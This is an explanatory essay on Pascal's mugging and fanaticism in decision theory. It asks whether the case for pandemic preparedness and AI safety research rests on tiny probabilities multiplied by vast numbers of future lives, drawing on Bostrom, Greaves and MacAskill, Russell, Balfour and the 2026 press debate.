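# Are longtermist projects a form of Pascal's mugging?

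## What Pascal's mugging is, and what it is compared with

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous benefit in return, or threatens an enormous harm if you refuse. You think the stranger's claim is very unlikely to be true. But the stranger can name a benefit or harm so large that, even after you multiply it by that tiny probability, paying comes out as the better choice. Most people who consider the case think you should still refuse, and the puzzle is to explain why.

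Some philosophers and charities argue that people should spend much more on preventing human extinction, because even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal. Critics reply that this is the mugger's argument in a more respectable form.

### Expected value

Both arguments rely on expected value. To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses the example of a lottery ticket. A 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. At a price of £2, the ticket is a good buy by this measure, even though 99 buyers in 100 will lose their £2.

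Expected value theory is the rule that one option is better than another if and only if its expected value is higher. This is unremarkable for insurance or a modest bet, but it causes trouble because the rule applies however small the probability and however large the value. A one-in-a-million chance of £3 million counts for exactly as much as the ticket above, and so does a one-in-a-trillion chance of £3 trillion.

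### The two original muggers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in his blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who threatens that, unless he is given five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation we supposedly live in to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The stranger's number has one more arrow.

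Yudkowsky chose such an absurdly large number with a particular reasoner in mind, one who applies Occam's razor in a strict mathematical form called Solomonoff induction. This reasoner bases the starting probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra binary digit halves the probability. Magic powers from outside the simulation take a long program to describe, so the stranger's story starts out extremely improbable. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes a very short program, so adding it to the story barely lowers the probability while multiplying the stakes beyond any physical comparison. Yudkowsky's illustration is a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. In general, a Pascal's mugging is a case in which a promised payoff grows faster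 than its credibility shrinks, so that an absurd choice has the higher expected value.

Some readers replied under the post that the stranger might just as well kill all those people because you *did* pay, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky had already seen that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the tiny difference is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and outweighs every other consideration. They probably don't cancel exactly, since, as another reader answered, people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do this calculation without any human sense that something had gone wrong. He had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

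Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a short dialogue with smaller numbers, which makes it easier to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley. Pascal agrees that he maximises expected utility. He measures utility in happy days of life, with no upper limit. He is not averse to risk, and he values later days as much as earlier ones.

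The mugger first offers Pascal money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal refuses. He says there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres in return for his 10, but the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower, because he doubts the man has that much. As long as Pascal's estimate of the chance falls fast enough as the promised sum rises, the mugger can't persuade him by promising more.

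The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is about one in a quadrillion. He thinks the chance that the man both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger says how much happiness he is offering only after Pascal has settled on these probabilities.

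Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, or 1 util. If the mugger promised him 10 quadrillion happy days, with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping the promise, the offer would have an expected value of 1 util and Pascal would break even. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At the same probability, that offer has an expected value of 100 utils, which leaves Pascal an expected gain of 99 after subtracting the wallet. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

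The promised life is roughly 200,000 times as long as the present age of the universe, and by Pascal's own estimate there is a 99.99999999999999% chance that he loses his money for nothing. Greater scepticism would not have saved him, because if he had put the chance of the promise being kept at one in 10³⁰, a promise of 10³² happy days would have produced the same surplus.

### What is odd about the mugger's offer

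Several things are wrong with this transaction at once, and it matters which of them carries the weight.

One objection to the mugging is that sensible people ignore chances as small as one in 10 quadrillion. *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, an unpublished draft by Kaczmarek, compares two offers. In the first, a shifty man promises that, for your pocket change, he will use a spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and will release it, also for your pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people feel the same, even if the two offers have equal expected value. If so, the low probability can't be the only objection. But because the spell would save a quadrillion people and the medicine only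 millions, equal expected values require the spell to be far less probable than the snow, so someone could still blame the size of the probability.

The mugger can also raise the payoff at will, whereas the warlord is limited by the number of children and the amount of medicine. Pascal was safe for the same reason while the offer was in livres, because a purse can hold only so many. Bostrom's mugger makes his task easier by getting Pascal to commit to a probability before he says how much he is promising. Kaczmarek's man and Yudkowsky's stranger name the number at the outset, so the victim is free to believe them less the more they promise. The whole problem is then whether belief can rationally fall as fast as the promised payoff grows, which it cannot for a reasoner of the kind Yudkowsky described.

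The evidence for the mugger's claim is his own word. Bostrom's mugger says "Trust me!", argues that this must count at least a little in favour of what he claims, and points to his pale face and black clothes as further signs. An assertion does count for something, but a liar would say the same things in the same clothes, and Pascal has no way to check the claim. He knows of no earlier case of the magic working, has no account of how it works, and can't test any part of the claim on a smaller scale. He gives the story a probability of one in 10 quadrillion mostly because he can't rule it out, not because he has estimated how often such things happen.

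The last oddity appears only when you consider more than one encounter. Losing ten livres once matters little, but a policy of paying could lose much more, because anyone can say what the mugger says. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own reluctance came from an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make", and one commenter under his post complained that a person who took such threats seriously would be at the mercy of anyone willing to make unfounded assertions with big enough numbers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story from this point. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two consider how far that would help him plan to avoid future muggings. The worry depends on someone being able to respond to what you do. Asteroids don't respond to our preparations for them, though those preparations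 may lead more people to ask for funding.

### Pascal's wager

The name comes from an older argument, which the real Pascal left in his notes for the *Pensées*. He argued that you should believe in God, or at least take steps towards believing, because it is the best bet. In the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the value of having wagered for God when there is none. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

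∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = ∞,

while the expected utility of wagering against is finite. The value of *p* makes no difference provided that it is positive and not infinitely small.

The infinite reward makes the argument powerful but also opens it to objections. Some critics deny that infinite utility makes sense. Others point out that there are many possible gods, including, in Yudkowsky's example, a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. If each offers an infinite reward, the rewards are all the same size, and it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

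Neither reply works against the mugger, because he offers only finite rewards, to which ordinary arithmetic applies. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says he has begun to doubt infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. Someone who rejects the wager may therefore still need a separate reason to refuse the mugger. Unlike the promise of salvation, the mugger's offer is also tailored to its victim, since he hears how strongly Pascal doubts him and sets the reward to match.

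### Fanaticism

The general principle in dispute is fanaticism, the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the payoff is large enough. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, describes it as the view that you should be willing to accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of a gain, if the gain is large enough.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives the exact statement. Take any probability ε greater than zero, as tiny as you like, and any finite value *v*. Then there is some finite value *V*, large enough that

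- a gamble that yields *V* with probability ε, and 0 otherwise,

is better than

- *v* for certain.

You choose ε and *v* first, and according to fanaticism, some suitable *V* exists whatever you chose. Fanaticism follows if expected value theory is right and value has no upper limit, because any *V* greater than *v*/ε will do. But Wilkinson defends the thesis with arguments that do not assume expected value theory.

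A mugging is a single case, with one probability, one price and one promised payoff, while fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities. You can refuse a particular mugger and remain a fanatic, for example because your belief in him falls as his promises grow, as Pascal's did when the mugger was offering livres. To reject fanaticism, you have to make the stronger claim that for some probability and some sure good, *no* payoff would be large enough to justify giving up the sure good for the bet. Similarly, accepting one bet at long odds, say one in a million, doesn't commit you to accepting bets no matter how long the odds.

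It is also possible to face a fanatical choice with no mugger anywhere in sight. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Nobody is threatening or cheating this donor, and still many people recoil from the second option when the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. (Wilkinson's definition needs no infinite payoff; a large enough finite number of lives raises the same difficulty.)

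Wilkinson reads Bostrom's dialogue as an attempt to show that fanatical verdicts are absurd. Kaczmarek complains that writers on both sides have assumed we must either accept both fanaticism and muggings or reject both. He thinks a fanatic can consistently refuse the mugger.

### The projects

Most of the people whom critics accuse of falling for a mugging are longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, which is close to the wording MacAskill settled on in *'Longtermism'* in 2021. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that improving the far future is the most important feature of our most important decisions. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, distinguishes a version about the value of our actions from a version about what we ought to do. These differ because someone could accept that an action would do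 the most good but deny that anybody has a duty to perform it.

The argument for strong longtermism starts from the number of people who may yet live. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people, a figure they regard as conservative. One way to protect those people's chance of existing is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This report considers two projects that aim to do so. Pandemic preparedness includes catching outbreaks early and having vaccines and protective equipment ready, and it focuses most on engineered diseases that could be far worse than natural ones. AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals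 people intend for them and to keep those systems under human control.

Arguments about such projects involve two probabilities. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given action changes whether it happens. In an estimate by Matheny that Greaves and colleagues cite, the baseline risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century is one in a million, and a $20 billion deflection system that halved that risk would have a difference-making probability of one in two million.

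Greaves and colleagues calculate the cost per life saved in the asteroid example. One two-millionth of 100 trillion people is 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. They think work against engineered pandemics might be even cheaper. Four years after his dialogue, Bostrom also put an enormous expected value on tiny reductions in existential risk. On paper, this is the calculation Pascal did in the alley, where a small probability multiplied by a vast number gives a product far larger than the cost.

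People may refuse the mugger because his story is so improbable, because he can inflate the reward as he pleases, because they have only his word for it, or because they would soon be paying everyone who tried the same trick. Some of these reasons may also count against pandemic preparedness or AI safety research. Does whatever justifies refusing the mugger also justify refusing these projects?

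## The case that arguments about extinction risk repeat the mugging

The critics' case begins with a sum that Bostrom published in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten quadrillion. Now suppose that some action lowers the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected value of the action is

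10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is a hundred million lives for a change in the odds too small for anyone to detect. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ a conservative estimate because it assumes that humanity never leaves Earth.

### Where the hundred million lives come from

If you count only the eight billion people now alive, the same 10⁻⁸ cut in risk saves 80 lives in expectation. That is worthwhile, but it wouldn't outrank everything else a government could spend money on. Counting people in the distant future makes the value more than a million times larger, and it would do so for any other cut in risk, however small.

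Critics compare this reasoning to the mugger's. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger lets Pascal choose a probability and then promises enough happy days to outweigh it. A fundraiser who multiplies by 10¹⁶ lives can accommodate a sceptic's doubts almost as easily. If the sceptic says the project would cut the risk by only a thousandth as much, the expected number of lives saved is still 100,000.

The billion years come from estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable, though, so the fundraiser didn't invent them and can't increase them at will. Those estimates limit the payoff as long as humanity stays on Earth, but the limit no longer applies once people might settle space. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that there will be about 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their estimate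 rises to 10²⁷ if humanity settles the Solar System and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way, or 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds are also possible.

These scenarios differ so much in size that the largest one you give any credence to tends to determine the expected number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% credence in humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number, so it hardly matters how you divide the rest of your credence among the smaller futures. They think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that space settlement won't happen.

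That may be right, but the critic can also object to the payoff, which is now itself the product of a small probability and a gigantic number. With 10³² expected people, a cut in risk of 10⁻²⁴ is enough to produce Bostrom's hundred million lives. Supporters don't have to use such figures (the asteroid calculation by Greaves and colleagues used only 100 trillion people), but expected value theory doesn't seem to allow them to leave the figures out.

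### A pint of beer

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging that uses academic writing on existential risk. In a quiet pub, a stranger approaches a descendant of Pascal who maximises expected utility as his ancestor did. The stranger hands him some papers, including pages from Bostrom's 2013 paper. The descendant suspects a forgery, but he checks online and finds that the papers are real. He agrees that ten quadrillion people could live in the future if nothing wipes humanity out first.

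The stranger then tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to manufacture an airborne disease that will kill everyone within a couple of years. The brewery whose beer Pascal is drinking also develops vaccines, and only its vaccine could be ready in time, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. This pub is the only one that stocks the beer. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the brewery can pay the bill and finish the vaccine. The stranger says he would buy it himself, but he has left his wallet at home.

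Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. He gives the rest of the story, about the brewery and its bill, a probability of one in a million if the plague is real. The chance that both parts are true is therefore 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives makes the pint worth ten lives in expectation.

Pascal then objects that even if he averts this plague, something else is 99% likely to wipe out humanity before the billion years are up. The stranger therefore divides his estimate by a hundred, which leaves 0.1 lives. (This concedes too much, because it gives no value to the people who would live between the plague and the later extinction.) Counting 20,000 days to a life, he says the pint is still worth two hundred days, though 0.1 lives would be 2,000 days.

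Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, so £2 spent on them saves less than a thousandth of a life. By Pascal's reckoning, spending £2 on a drink for a stranger is worth a tenth of a life, so it does over a hundred times as much good as giving the money to a malaria charity.

Pascal would also find it harder to protect himself here than his ancestor did in the alley, who could doubt the mugger more as the promised sum rose. In the pub, the size of the payoff depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable, which is no evidence about whether the stranger is lying about a brewery. The size of the future therefore gives Pascal no reason to lower his credence in the story.

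Balfour's mugger is at a disadvantage because he can't simply improve his offer once Pascal has named his odds. If Pascal had put the odds of the whole story at one in 10²⁰, the pint would have been worth a millionth of a life, or less than an hour, after dividing by a hundred to correct for later extinction. The mugger would then have gone without his pint, unless he had brought up the possibility of settling the Milky Way. With 10³² expected lives in the calculation, the pint is worth ten billion lives at the same odds, even after the same correction.

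### Every choice a mugging

Pascal buys the pint. The stranger then warns him that he will be mugged at every waking moment for the rest of his life, without a mugger. Pascal bought the pint because doing so had a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but almost anything he does has some tiny chance of causing or preventing it.

The stranger gives the example of choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, so if Pascal drives there, he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the threat of nuclear war. The stranger concludes that Pascal ought to drive to the other shop. Pascal replies that the shop near the diplomats has calming light blue branding, while the other shop's is a fierce orange. His custom helps keep the blue shop open, and a future leader who shops there may become slightly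 less likely to act rashly. So perhaps he should go to the blue shop after all. Since anyone can make up such stories about either shop, Pascal proposes to treat their effects on extinction as equal and go to whichever suits him.

The stranger says this would be an error. Being able to tell a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and even a tiny difference between them is enough to decide which shop to choose. Suppose one shop saves Pascal ten minutes, which is about a five-millionth of a hundred-year life. With 10¹⁴ expected future lives at stake (the ten quadrillion, less 99%), a difference in extinction risk of two in 10²¹ outweighs the ten minutes. Nobody could claim to know that two drives across town carry the same extinction risk to that precision.

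In reply to worries of this kind, Greaves and MacAskill accept that even trivial acts will have enormous consequences in the long run, partly because they change which people are later born. But when you choose between two shops, you have no idea which choice will have better long-run effects. These unpredictable effects therefore plausibly cancel out when you compare expected values, and you can decide based on what you can foresee. Spending on AI safety research is different, they say, because the researchers are trying to make AI safer. The results are very uncertain, but it would be too pessimistic to insist that the research is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

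This answers part of Balfour's point. The expected value that Greaves and MacAskill have in mind depends on what the agent has reason to believe when he chooses. If Pascal has no evidence about which of the two drives is riskier, the actual difference in their risks doesn't affect that expected value. In Greaves and MacAskill's own example, going to the blue shop may change which children are born centuries from now, but nothing about the shop suggests that those children will be better or worse than the ones who would otherwise have existed. For every good outcome, Pascal has exactly as much reason to expect a corresponding bad one.

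In the envoy case, Pascal does have a reason, though an extremely weak one, to think that driving past diplomats is bad for peace. He might instead crash into an envoy who was about to start a war, but it would be a strange coincidence if he found the two possibilities exactly equally likely, and any difference in probability is multiplied by 10¹⁴. Pascal suggests just treating the effects as equal. That amounts to ignoring differences in probability because they are small, which may be sensible but is inconsistent with expected value theory.

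Someone who maximises expected value could decline to worry about the route, because an hour spent comparing shops for their effect on nuclear war could go to something with a better chance of preventing one. This spares Pascal the constant vigilance that the stranger prescribes, but he still has to pick a shop, and even a slight leaning towards one of the stories will decide which. Concern about extinction also still determines how he spends the hour. The stranger asks whether Pascal would be prepared to kill if the expected utilities favoured it. Balfour's Pascal only maximises expected value, so he can't refuse on moral grounds. Greaves and MacAskill would refuse on those grounds, since they think that serious prohibitions can hold even when the stakes are very high, and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good.

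More importantly, the cancelling-out reply doesn't address the first half of the dialogue. It distinguishes AI safety research from grocery shopping because the research has an intended effect, which keeps its possible benefits and harms from cancelling out. But the same is true of buying the pint. If the stranger's story is true, buying it saves humanity, and Pascal has no comparable reason to think that buying it would doom humanity. The reply gives both the research and the pint a positive expected value, so a longtermist who wants to fund the research but refuse to buy the pint needs a different reason.

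### Almost certainly for nothing

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, framed the worry in terms of what a person sacrifices. He began with a case in which the sacrifice seems right. Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19, so she skips her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. She has very probably disappointed her mother for no benefit. Most people would still say she chose well, so a critic can't object to a sacrifice merely because it will probably achieve nothing.

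Russell then discussed a 2003 paper by Bostrom about settling other galaxies. By Russell's account, the paper's most conservative estimate implies that cutting existential risk by one in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who acted on this would have a 99.9999999999999999999999% chance of letting 100,000 people die for nothing. This person reasons in the same way as Kayla, and expected value theory provides no cutoff between their cases.

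Russell thinks we face this choice in practice, because we could take resources that would prevent thousands of cases of malaria and use them to reduce very slightly the risk of an extreme catastrophe from climate change, AI or pandemics. He called our predicament "puzzling and troubling", and said he didn't know whether fanaticism was true. But he gave no number for "very slightly", and the comparison depends on that number. A donor who reduces the risk by close to one in 10²⁴ is in the second case, while one who reduces it by one in a thousand is much more like Kayla.

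Greaves and MacAskill compare Bostrom's mugging to a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet intuitively it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They consider this problem one of the most likely ways their case for longtermism could fail, although they tentatively conclude that it holds.

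### The charge in the 2026 debate about AI

A version of the complaint appeared in the press in 2026, as people who work at AI companies warned that AI might kill everyone. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". In response, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argued that people will accept almost any sacrifice once they include extinction in the calculation. The severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood, and the argument should rest on the likelihood.

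The article's model of good practice comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 some of the physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions couldn't release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945. So the article's complaint is compatible with investigating even an outlandish claim about extinction, and is directed at people who rely on the size of the disaster instead of investigating the claim.

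Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reached a similar conclusion using a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In warnings about AI, he observed, the exposure is at most every human life from some moment in the next decade until the sun burns out. With exposure that large, the risk would be enormous even if the other two terms were minute. Benthall added that much more mundane harms are far likelier. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that far-fetched talk of extinction has drawn attention away from more plausible catastrophes that would kill fewer people.

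One writer on international relations came close to the reasoning these critics describe, arguing in *We're all going to die?* that even if the odds are minuscule, the consequences are so large that the subject is worth discussing. But discussing a subject requires much less sacrifice than handing over a wallet, as the mugger demanded, or forgoing the chance to prevent thousands of malaria cases, as Russell's donor does.

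The sports and culture site Defector parodied arguments about extinction risk in *What If We Could Have A Future?*, which gives blogs a two percent chance of bringing the planets into alignment within a decade and concludes that you should throw money at blogs to make sure they have guardrails. This misses as a parody of Pascal's mugging, because two percent is far higher than one in a quadrillion. The piece is mocking the use of a made-up number. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, makes the same complaint.

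One of the Anthropic employees whom Defector mocks had put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. On that estimate, the danger isn't remote. A critic can still answer that this figure is a baseline risk, and that the case for donating depends on the difference-making probability, which is the chance that the donation prevents extinction. That chance may be almost zero even if extinction is quite likely, and it could then take a vast future to make the donation look worthwhile.

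The case for reducing extinction risk doesn't always depend on counting future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained why he had joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He wrote that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of the people alive today, and it doesn't count anyone born later. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a new institute might not achieve it. But even if the reduction were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives saved would still be about eight thousand.

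Balfour showed that one way of arguing for preventing extinction would also oblige you to buy a stranger a pint. Anyone who relies on that argument must either accept the obligation or give up maximising expected value. Supporters of pandemic preparedness and AI safety research say they don't rely on it, because the probabilities in their case are far larger than any Pascal named in Balfour's pub example.

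## The case that these projects rest on ordinary probabilities

Someone thinking of joining an AI safety team in 2015 might have reasoned like this. There is a 10% chance that humanity will create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, within the next hundred years. If people work on the problem harder and earlier, there is a 30% chance that they can solve it. A team of five suitable people who start now and carry on for their whole working lives would contribute a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. The chance that the team makes the difference is then

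0.10 × 0.003 = 0.0003,

or 0.03%. Split five ways, that is 0.006% each, or about one chance in 17,000.

This calculation doesn't use the number of people who might live in the future. The probability depends on how likely the danger is and how much five people could do about it, and the value of success only needs to be considered afterwards. Defenders of AI safety research say most of them reason this way. They compare themselves to a scientist looking for a malaria cure, or an extra health worker sent to contain an Ebola outbreak. Neither is likely to be the person who makes the difference, but few people would call either a victim of Pascal's mugging.

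These estimates may be much too high. Five people would have increased the effort of 2015 by about a fifth, which made the estimate of a hundredth look reasonable, but they would add a smaller share to a larger field. Their work also matters only if the outcome is close, and it changes nothing if advanced AI turns out to be safe anyway or if the problem is too hard for any realistic effort to solve. People in the field also suspect that some of its well-regarded projects increase the danger, so the chance of doing harm has to be subtracted from the total.

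These are objections to the estimate, though, and you can answer them with a better one. If each of the three factors is ten times too high, each team member's chance of making the difference falls to about one in 17 million. That is a poor chance, but still 60 million times the probability that Pascal gave the stranger's story in Balfour's pub.

### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

The precautions people already take are one guide to how small a probability must be before a sensible person ignores it.

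Jet engines fail about once every 400,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a 5% chance of experiencing a failure. Airliners nevertheless have more than one engine and can reach a nearby airport if one stops. Pilots practise for engine failure in a simulator and, before each flight, plan what they will do if an engine fails during take-off. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of a failed engine, and one pilot's planning before one flight removes only part of that risk. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, but most passengers would be angry to find out.

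Flying is so safe partly because thousands of people take precautions that each make little difference. Engineers and inspectors keep buildings from collapsing in the same way. Many people who work on existential risk hope that the danger will likewise turn out to be remote already, and that each of them is making it slightly more so.

These examples suggest that a probability of one in a million or more isn't small enough to make acting on it a mugging. Smaller probabilities may also be large enough, and the examples leave open whether we should treat one in 10⁶⁰ differently. A precaution against a one-in-a-million risk may still not be worth taking. If the danger from AI is a hundred times less likely than you thought, working on it is a hundred times less promising, other things being equal, and something else may be a better use of your time. Airlines may also spend too much on safety,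 but showing that would require comparing the costs with the benefits, and the small risk would still count in that comparison.

Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, as does driving 500 miles. It doesn't seem fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt to guard against a risk that small. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They get this figure by multiplying a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century by a 1% chance that the money would prevent it. One in 100,000 is ten times the risk that the cyclist is guarding against.

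The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cyclist's one in a million is the baseline risk of dying, while the one in 100,000 is the probability that the $1 billion makes a difference. Helmets and seat belts don't save everyone who would otherwise have died. Greaves and MacAskill also suppose in the paper that a seat belt reduces the risk of a fatal accident by a third. If so, wearing one for 500 miles has about a one-in-three-million chance of saving your life. Correcting the comparison helps their argument, since people fasten their seat belts for a chance thirty times smaller than the one Greaves and MacAskill claim for the $1 billion.

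### Looking for asteroids

Governments also spend money to guard against very unlikely disasters. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all those at least ten kilometres across in over 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining risk of a collision with an asteroid at least ten kilometres across is one in 150 million over the next hundred years.

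To estimate what the survey achieved, they assume that such a collision would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that advance warning would let us reduce that risk by a twentieth. They calculate that every $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The whole $71 million therefore bought about a one in three billion chance of preventing extinction. This is thousands of times smaller than one in a million, yet people don't usually regard the survey as an example of gullibility.

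But there are other reasons to look for asteroids. An asteroid a kilometre across could kill a great many people without threatening the species, and asteroids of that size are far more common than ones large enough to cause extinction. A taxpayer who didn't care about a one-in-three-billion chance of preventing extinction could still support the survey because of these smaller asteroids.

A better test would be a search for the large asteroids alone. Greaves and MacAskill report that finding any that remain would cost at most another $1.2 billion. Under the same assumptions, spending that money would have about a one-in-300-billion chance of preventing extinction. They calculate that the search would do more good than bednets if we expect 10¹⁸ future people, but not if we expect only 10¹⁴. A critic could fairly call the search Pascalian, because it needs an enormous future to make up for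 a tiny probability. AI safety research has far better odds if Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is anywhere near right.

### A likely disaster and an unlikely rescue

People who are worried about AI sometimes give a quicker answer to the charge of mugging. They say that an AI catastrophe is quite likely, perhaps 10% or more, so trying to prevent one can't be a Pascal's mugging.

A thought experiment shows what is wrong with this answer. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten quadrillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't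 be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

You would still keep your wallet, because an even chance of disaster is no reason to think that paying this man would prevent it. The example doesn't depend on God either. If an asteroid had an even chance of hitting the Earth and the stranger claimed he could deflect it, you would be just as unwilling to pay. The baseline risk only sets an upper limit on the difference-making probability, since nobody can reduce a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points.

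The quick answer works better for governments than for individuals. It relies on the unstated assumption that if an AI catastrophe is likely, whoever is acting could do a good deal to prevent it. Many people would accept that about a determined government, but it is much harder to believe about one person.

You can accept all this and still think that your own chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough. How AI turns out seems to be undecided, and you are perhaps four introductions away from the presidents and chief executives who will have the most influence on it, so you can influence them through other people. Your chance of averting a catastrophe must therefore be far better than the chance that a mugger in an alley has the supernatural powers he claims.

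Influencing the president through a chain of four introductions is no doubt more likely than the mugger's claim being true, but so is almost anything. Suppose each link in the chain has a 1% chance of holding. Your chance of influencing the president is then one in 100 million, and the president's decision would still have to be the one that prevents the catastrophe. Your chance might be much higher if you are more persuasive or have better contacts. You can't tell from the number of introductions alone whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

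### One donor's share

Greaves and MacAskill do give a figure for a single donor. They imagine a philanthropist who contributes $10,000, and they suppose that the gift achieves its proportional share of what the larger sum would achieve. Since $10,000 is a 100,000th of $1 billion, the philanthropist's chance of averting a catastrophe is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in ten billion. (Their 2021 working paper has "$10 billion" at this point, which would make the answer one in 100 billion. The answer it gives is one in ten billion, and its original estimate was for $1 billion, so the extra zero is evidently a slip.)

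Greaves and MacAskill argue that even a gift as small as $10,000 has a proportional effect, because organisations working on these risks accept donations of every size and would do more with more money. They also think the first donations probably do more good per dollar than later ones, because sensible donors fund the best projects first. If so, someone who gives after the first $1 billion has arrived should expect less than one in ten billion.

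They admit that they are unlikely to find an everyday decision that rests on such a small probability without our regarding it as fanatical. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive. If driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, driving one mile carries a risk of one in 500 million, and reducing that by a third gives the seat belt about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving your life. This is still several times the philanthropist's chance. They also wonder whether this small chance is really why we wear seat belts on short journeys. Many drivers would probably say they do it out of habit or because the law requires it.

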